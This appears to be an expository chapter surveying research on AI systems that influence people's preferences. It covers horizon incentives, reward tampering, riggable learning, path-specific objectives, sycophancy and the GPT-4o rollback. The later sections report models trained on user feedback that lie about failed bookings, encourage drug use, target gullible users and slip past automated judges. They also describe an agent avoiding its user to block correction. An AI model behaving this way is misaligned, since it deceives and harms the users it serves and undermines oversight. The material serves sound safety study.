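The office-supplies robot had a reason to persuade someone only if enough rounds remained to recover what the persuasion lost. A system with a short horizon might therefore leave people alone, and a myopic system, which counts only the present step, might be the safest of all. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

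- *It makes more kinds of influence possible.* If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes never gets to the end and can't discover that it pays.
- *It gives influence time to pay off.* Converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses reward on the first day and pays only from a horizon of three days.
- *It brings later costs into the calculation.* If people come to resent what the system did to them, only a system with a long enough horizon counts the loss.

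The first two effects are reasons for a short horizon and the third is a reason for a long one.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the second effect. It covers problems in which a person can have only two reward parameters, the original $\theta_A$ and the influenced $\theta_B$, nothing happens by chance, and nobody who has reached $\theta_B$ can return. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ satisfies

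$$\bar r(\pi, s_B, \theta_B) - \max_{\pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) > \epsilon,$$

where $s_B$ is the state just after the change, $s_0$ is the starting state, $\epsilon$ is a positive number, and $\pi_A$ ranges over the policies that never change her. In words, the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

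As with the office-supplies robot, a gain at every later step eventually outweighs a one-time loss. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If his conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and no single objection from natural Bob, however strong, could protect him at every horizon.

### Clickbait

A shorter planning horizon can be less safe, and Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting reader rates an ordinary article 5 and clickbait 8, but after one piece of clickbait she is disillusioned and rates everything 1. A myopic system shows her clickbait at once because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two days ahead can get a total of 9 by showing clickbait today, 10 by never showing it, and 13 by showing an ordinary article today and clickbait tomorrow. If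 it makes a new plan every morning, it always puts the clickbait off until tomorrow, so she never sees any. If there is a real last day, it shows her clickbait then, because the low ratings that would follow fall outside the horizon.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They warn that longer horizons could make another kind of influence worthwhile. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to learn that clickbait drives people away could also learn how to addict them.

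Some influence pays only at middling horizons. In one of the paper's worked examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing her earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Over $H$ steps, for $H$ above 2, influence earns

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41,$$

which is more than $H$ only for horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one. So a designer who knows exactly which kind of influence to worry about can choose a horizon that discourages it, but no horizon is safe against every kind.

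### Myopic learners that don't stay myopic

Setting the horizon to one step also doesn't guarantee that a learning system will behave myopically. Krueger and colleagues distinguish absent incentives from hidden ones, which exist in the environment even though the learner behaves as if they didn't. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

They tested this with a small game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −1/2, but a myopic learner, which counts only the present round, should always defect. Cooperation represents accepting a loss now to change the world in a way that brings reward later, which a myopic learner is supposed to avoid.

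Simple learners did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its present reward, yet populations often came to cooperate. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and the benefit from that earlier cooperation raises its score when the selection step compares learners. Large populations and frequent selection made cooperation more likely.

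Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time although its horizon was one step. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly defected after defecting, which earned −1/2, or cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0. Its estimates therefore mixed up the effect of the present move with the effect of the last one.

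A company could unintentionally reveal a hidden incentive in the same way. Suppose it trains several myopic recommenders and every few months keeps the one with the most engaged users. None of the recommenders plans ahead, but the company's choice favours any that happen to make users easier to engage.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. In the game, this reduced cooperation to near the level of simple learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

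It didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender. The simulated user types have different interests, become more interested in the topics they are shown, and visit more often if they like the recommendations. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may pass a safety test because they are too weak to exploit the incentive.

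### Protecting the learning process

A machine that learns what people want while acting on that knowledge can gain by influencing what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties that would prevent this. They illustrate these properties with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as settling the matter. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if "banker" is the right answer, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if "doctor" is.

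Let $h$ be a history of what the learner has done and seen, and $R$ a reward function. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the learner can expect to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h],$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any point in the history onwards. It is *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the world settles which reward function is right and the history is only evidence about that fact:

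$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be open to influence. Which property the child's process has depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
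| Each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other says | Yes | No |
| The mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the answer. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the mother. It will ask her even if doing so carries an extra one-point penalty, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is still more than 1. Asking her is then worse by both reward functions, but the child still prefers to ask her because of what it will "learn". Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process either has this flaw already or has it after some relabelling of its reward functions.

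The middle case shows why being unriggable isn't enough. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected result is an even chance of each career, but in a world where the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. The danger is clearer in a chess example, where a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

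Riggable learners may also avoid learning. In an experiment on a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues put money on one side of an agent and a stethoscope on the other. The agent's model correctly predicted that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, it gave each reward function half the weight. It took the money without asking, for an expected reward of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, where the 0.1 is the penalty for one move. Under the reward function the parents would have given it, it earned −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

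### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem under the name *feedback tampering*, in which an agent influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe a riggable process as similar to one with an incentive for feedback tampering. The two papers use "uninfluenceable" differently. Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its *expected* output doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.

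In one example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent walks past its user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the reward settings itself. A standard agent gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collecting them all.

One solution is for the agent to evaluate all its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. But if the agent accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user to prevent the correction, which is a form of lock-in. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if it will never be corrected, so that it neither seeks out nor avoids the user.

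Their proof assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is plausible when the reward function is a file on a computer, but false when it is a person's preferences, because she acts on them too. A system that judges everything by her present preferences can therefore still gain by changing them, if the change leads her to do something her present self wants done. The assistant that frightened a man into drinking more water gained in this way.

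Everitt and colleagues also analyse methods that, like the assistance game, treat feedback only as evidence of what the user wants. They call this *direct learning*. Under assumptions like the one about privacy, the agent can gain from the user's feedback only by making it more informative. This incentive is mostly welcome, but it doesn't rule out the agent interrogating the user forcefully. The result also assumes that θ stays fixed, as the assistance game does.

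Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope:

- Tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, and it can't affect what it is supposed to learn.
- Tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, and it can write the message itself.
- Tell it to maximise what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, and it again gains nothing by interfering.

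A system that is learning what a person will want next year can influence what it learns, because those preferences haven't formed yet. It can't change her initial preferences or the ones she would have developed without it, but judging the system by either has drawbacks. Using her initial preferences, for example, can lock her into them.

Uninfluenceable learning also makes it harder to correct mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle much in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent following the hypothetical envelope may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in the hypothetical world.

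### Cutting the path through the person

The hypothetical envelope protects the source of the reward function. A related method changes how the system scores its plans. It starts from a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from the system's actions to whatever they affect and from there to its reward. Under the test in *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward.

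The posts a recommender shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so a recommender rewarded for clicks can gain by changing her opinions. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding it instead for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of her original opinions. Changing her opinions then has no effect on its reward, though it still gets more reward for showing her posts she would like.

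Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea to long series of actions. They divide the state of the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part $Z$, such as a user's preferences. A part of the state is delicate if designers can't easily say what they want for it and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. An ordinary system scores an action $a$ by the total reward $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is how the delicate part would develop after $a$. Under a *path-specific objective*, the score is

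$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. So the system predicts everything else as if it had done $a$, but predicts her preferences as if it had done $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control $Z$, since no path in the new calculation leads from the action to $Z$.

If the default for Bob is to leave him alone, ten days of conspiracy theories score −1,000 and ten quiet days score 100. The system also has no reason to frighten the man who drinks too little water, because it would predict his drinking from his old target and so expect the scare to have no effect. Judging results by his old preferences would give it a reason, because that method counts the extra glass of water that his new fear makes him drink.

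Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot fetching an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing in it, and the robot can push him into a river. An ordinary robot pushes him. With a path-specific objective that treats his position as delicate, the robot takes the long way, because it scores the short way as if he were still there. If he falls in by accident, though, the robot takes the short way. It doesn't use him as a means, but its objective doesn't reward it for helping him out of the river either.

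### Side effects remain

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them through actions it chooses for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state *stable* if such side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the state is stable, and they admit that stability is hard to prove.

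They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people hold on to theirs under pressure from many directions. But they also describe how this could fail. Suppose the content that someone finds most interesting, given her current beliefs, also radicalises her. A recommender designed only to interest her will radicalise her anyway. Similarly, the reluctant poet Derek ends up hating writing, although his assistant gains from getting him to write and not from making him hate it.

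The news recommender simulation of Krueger and colleagues gave them a test. Farquhar and colleagues trained recommenders with three versions of the path-specific objective, which differed in how they filled in the user's preferences:

- as a random recommender would have left them;
- by a fixed rule in which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular with her;
- as they were at the start.

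Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The random-recommender version did slightly better than the others. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate and eventually led to more drift.

None of the three stopped the drift. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. In this environment, an accurate recommender changes a user's interests faster, whether or not it gains by doing so, because it shows her the same topic more often.

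The method is also hard to apply outside a simulator. Experiments can't measure a path-specific effect unless it takes a single step, because nobody can observe a world in which an action affected everything except one person's preferences. Designers have to simulate that world or make further assumptions about it. They also have to draw the causal diagram, measure psychological states they can't see directly, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this last choice a complicated ethical decision.

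### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

If side effects matter as much as incentives, a designer could measure both. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before deploying a new recommender, designers predict how it would change its users and train it to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe.

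They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x$. The value she gets from an item is the product $x \cdot u_t$, which is large when the item matches her tastes. From the selection $s_t$ that the recommender offers, she picks item $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t},$$

where the first factor is how common such items are in the selection and β sets how reliably she picks what she likes best. The designers have to know this choice rule, but not how her preferences change. A neural network learns that from past records of what users saw and chose. Given her history, it predicts her next preferences, and the choice rule turns these into a predicted choice. Adding that choice to her history and repeating the process gives a simulated future under any recommender, including one that she has never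 used.

The designers then need a standard for which shifts are acceptable. Ideally, this would be how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. No data on this exist, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with the shifts that occur under a recommender that chooses content at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. They also use her initial preferences as a cruder standard.

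The distance between the shifts under a recommender $\pi$ and the safe ones is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item that she picks under $\pi$. It measures how much more she values her choices than she would have with the safe preferences. If a feed turns Bob into a believer and he then enjoys conspiracy videos that natural Bob would hate, $D$ is large.

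This measure counts only the items a person chooses, so it misses changes in how much she values everything else. Suppose someone would naturally like rock and jazz equally, but a recommender that plays only rock slowly makes her lose her taste for jazz. She values each rock song as much as she would have without the recommender, so $D$ is zero, although she has lost half of what she used to enjoy.

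### What the simulated recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody could check estimates of real users' preferences against the truth. At each step, the simulated users drifted towards preferences that better suited what they expected to see, while still giving weight to their current ones. Users chose more predictably in some regions of the environment, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

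The experimenters compared myopic recommenders with long-horizon ones, and trained each kind with and without a penalty. The penalised versions maximised the equally weighted sum of three scores: the value of the user's choices under the preferences the recommender produced, under her initial preferences, and under her natural preferences.

| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By her initial preferences | By her natural preferences | Sum |
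|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the sum, the penalised long-horizon recommender did best of the three. The myopic one did 40% worse than it, and the ordinary long-horizon one did 35% worse than the myopic one. The ordinary long-horizon recommender moved almost all users' preferences into one small region, and the myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

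The separate columns are more informative than their sum. The ordinary long-horizon recommender had the most engaged users, but they were choosing things that their earlier selves would have found worthless. A company that tracked only engagement would have picked this recommender. The penalised recommender's high total is less surprising, since the experimenters trained it to maximise the same sum they judged it by. They describe its loss of engagement as slight, but a company would notice it, because its engagement score of 5.28 is about 30% below the ordinary long-horizon recommender's 7.49 and also below the ordinary myopic recommender's score.

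These figures come from recommenders trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the neural network's predictions alone. The penalised recommender still did far better by the true preferences, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The network therefore ranked the two correctly but seriously underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one, which is an especially serious error in a safety check.

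The simulation shows that the method can work if people resemble the simulated users, but not whether they do or how large the shifts would be in practice. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. The simulated users' preferences depended on their beliefs about which items they would see, while real people also have beliefs about the world. The training records contained only ten steps for each user, and a wrong assumption about how users choose items would distort every estimate.

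The baseline is also questionable. Users' preferences drifted under the random recommender too, but towards the opposite region from where the trained recommenders took them. Nobody uses a random feed in ordinary life, so it is unclear why its effects should count as natural.

### What experiments with real feeds have found

Field experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results on how much feeds change people. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site with real YouTube videos and gave nearly 9,000 people, across four experiments, either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. The exposure was brief, so the result is evidence against fast radicalisation, but we can infer little from it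 about the effects of years of use.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,256 users of the social network X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension showed them more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. After ten days, their feelings towards the opposing party had shifted slightly, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

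*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This makes the one-way change in Carroll and colleagues' theorem look less artificial, and means turning a system off may not restore people's earlier preferences.

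All three experiments measured political opinions and feelings, which mix preferences with factual beliefs. They also compared one feed with another, so they can show that a feed influences people but not that it gains anything by doing so. Testing for that incentive would require a platform to assign similar users to either a myopic or a long-horizon recommender, and researchers outside the platform to ask them over many months what they want.

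## What happens when language models are trained on people's approval?

RLHF trains a language model to maximize something closer to approval than the clicks that feed-ranking software maximizes. People give high ratings to answers that are correct and useful, but also to answers that agree with them, flatter them or sound confident. Training a model to get higher ratings can therefore produce *sycophancy*, in which the model tells people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

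### Agreement wins ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They varied what the user revealed about her own views and found that the answers changed to suit her:

- The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument, poem or maths solution if the user said she liked it, and colder feedback if she said she disliked it.
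- They often backed down from correct answers when the user replied that she didn't think that was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- When the user suggested a wrong answer and added that she was really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%.
- When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often analysed it under the wrong name, although they could name the right poet if asked.

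To find out whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic used to train its models. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

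Even a tendency this small can have a large effect after training. If people choose the agreeable one of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of 0.24. The RLHF objective penalises drift from the earlier model with strength β, and the optimal policy multiplies the earlier model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 11, so a model that used to give each answer half the time would now give the agreeable one about 92% of the time.

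People also reward qualities other than agreeableness, so training on their approval has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, and two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. But two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

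Another experiment in the same study tested whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood. It used 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, with answers that either corrected it or agreed with it convincingly. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Since these workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, the agreeing answers succeeded by making a false claim sound true rather than by flattering the workers.

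*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from raw models, which have only learned to predict text, to released products. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version with further training. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result doesn't show that human ratings alone cause the behavior.

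Sycophancy may also be several tendencies rather than a single one that developers can reduce. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three forms of it in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the model's outputs identified the form only 58% of the time, but the three forms were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers measure sycophancy in five ways and have not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

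### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

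OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its other changes included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of each user, and OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

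User approval also affected the decision to launch. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reactions. Choosing a model this way resembles the selection step in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had played no part in training, a launch decision based on what users like would have favoured the more flattering model.

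OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The new weighting should help with flattery that users soon tire of.

### Training on simulated thumbs

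OpenAI's account can't show what happens if a developer keeps optimising for user ratings without stopping. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

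1. The model talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so that no situation came up twice in a run.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software marks the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

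KTO suits this kind of feedback because it learns from single replies marked good or bad, whereas ordinary RLHF needs someone to compare two replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues ran the procedure in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What earns high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk (one reply) | Has a strong urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gamble or steal | Supporting the urge | Encourage her, leave out the risks and sometimes explain how to do it |
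| Booking (two replies) | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails and she can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had failed, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on actions (two replies) | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip her medication | Her doing it, because the simulation then gives her a good experience | Play down the risks so that she goes ahead |
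| Politics (one reply) | Asks a question that reveals her opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model showed almost no harmful behaviour except some bad advice on actions and frequent agreement with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model mostly stopped acknowledging failed bookings, and a much larger share of users took the harmful action they were considering.

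The transcripts show behavior worse than the word "sycophancy" suggests. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It told an organ-transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make a huge difference. It also told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that their table was booked, although the booking tool had failed and returned an instruction not to provide false information.

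Nobody told the model to do any of this. KTO finds better-rated behaviour only by sampling replies at random, and the model's safety training often discouraged the best-rated replies, so Williams and colleagues had not assumed that KTO would find them. They saw the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

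### Targeting the gullible

Most people wouldn't give a thumbs up to a therapist who recommends heroin, so in a second version of the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest rewarded good advice. The model also saw notes on each user, written as if from earlier conversations. These described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent.

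Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully towards them and normally towards everyone else. In one comparison, it received the same message from two versions of Mateo, a chef who had lost his temper at work and at home. It offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible Mateo that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

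A small calculation with made-up ratings shows why this pays. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, and the others rate them 2 and 8. If the model thinks a user is gameable with probability $p$, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 5p + 8(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.6. If the model knows only that 2% of users are gameable, it should be honest with everybody. If it can tell who they are, it gains 4 points from each of them and loses nothing with the rest. The average rating rises only from 7.94 to 8.02, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

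In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues removed the notes about who was gullible and let users' opening messages differ instead. The model still learned whom to target. When the differences were subtle, it had trouble telling users apart after one message but not after two. When all users began identically, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal their type, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In another test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this cue faster than the one about gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible.

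*Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, the researchers' summary of their own work, suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share of all users. This is plausible, since a model can learn to talk about Paris even though very little of its training text is about Paris. If this is right, the rarity of such users doesn't protect a large company, because 2% of a hundred million users is two million.

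### Safety data and automated judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This barely reduced the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. The model did do better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

| Model | Agreeing with the user's answers | Biased feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
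| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking model lied to customers but scored exactly the same as before training. The therapy model trained with safety data still encouraged harmful urges, but it scored better than the original model on all three tests. The tests use ordinary questions without the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they mostly measure how the model treats users who don't give those cues.

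The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

The filtering failed for two different reasons. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed the subtler cases, even though its instructions in the booking setting said that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The filtered booking model stopped claiming false successes and began talking people out of booking. After failing to get a festival pass, it told a film lover that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll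 compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each behaviour is removed.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. The model seems to have learned from borderline examples that more encouragement gets more approval, and then gone further than any example it was trained on. This is the more worrying failure because a better judge of individual conversations might not fix it. Developers would also have to make sure that slightly worse replies don't consistently get higher ratings.

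Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, arguing, for example, that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. It occasionally described exploiting someone's vulnerability. The researchers had used KTO to train only the replies, but the written reasoning changed too. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence about whether the model "intends" to manipulate anyone.

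### How far do the simulations carry over?

Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be gameable, so their results don't indicate how often real users reward harmful replies. In their simulations, the booking tool failed every time, and users who took up harmful habits reported enjoying them. They call parts of this setup unrealistic and claim only that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions. They also used small models, but expect better training methods to exploit bad feedback more effectively.

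The results apply most directly to feedback from users, because users reveal their individual weaknesses to the model. A model has no information about individual hired labelers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labelers share. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. This fits their findings, but a few cases can't show that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

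For evidence from real people, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, with bonuses for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and programmers ten minutes for each program.

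After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, but barely more of the outputs were correct. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
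| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model learned to invent evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The programmers who evaluated the code spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs, so the evaluators had not become lazier.

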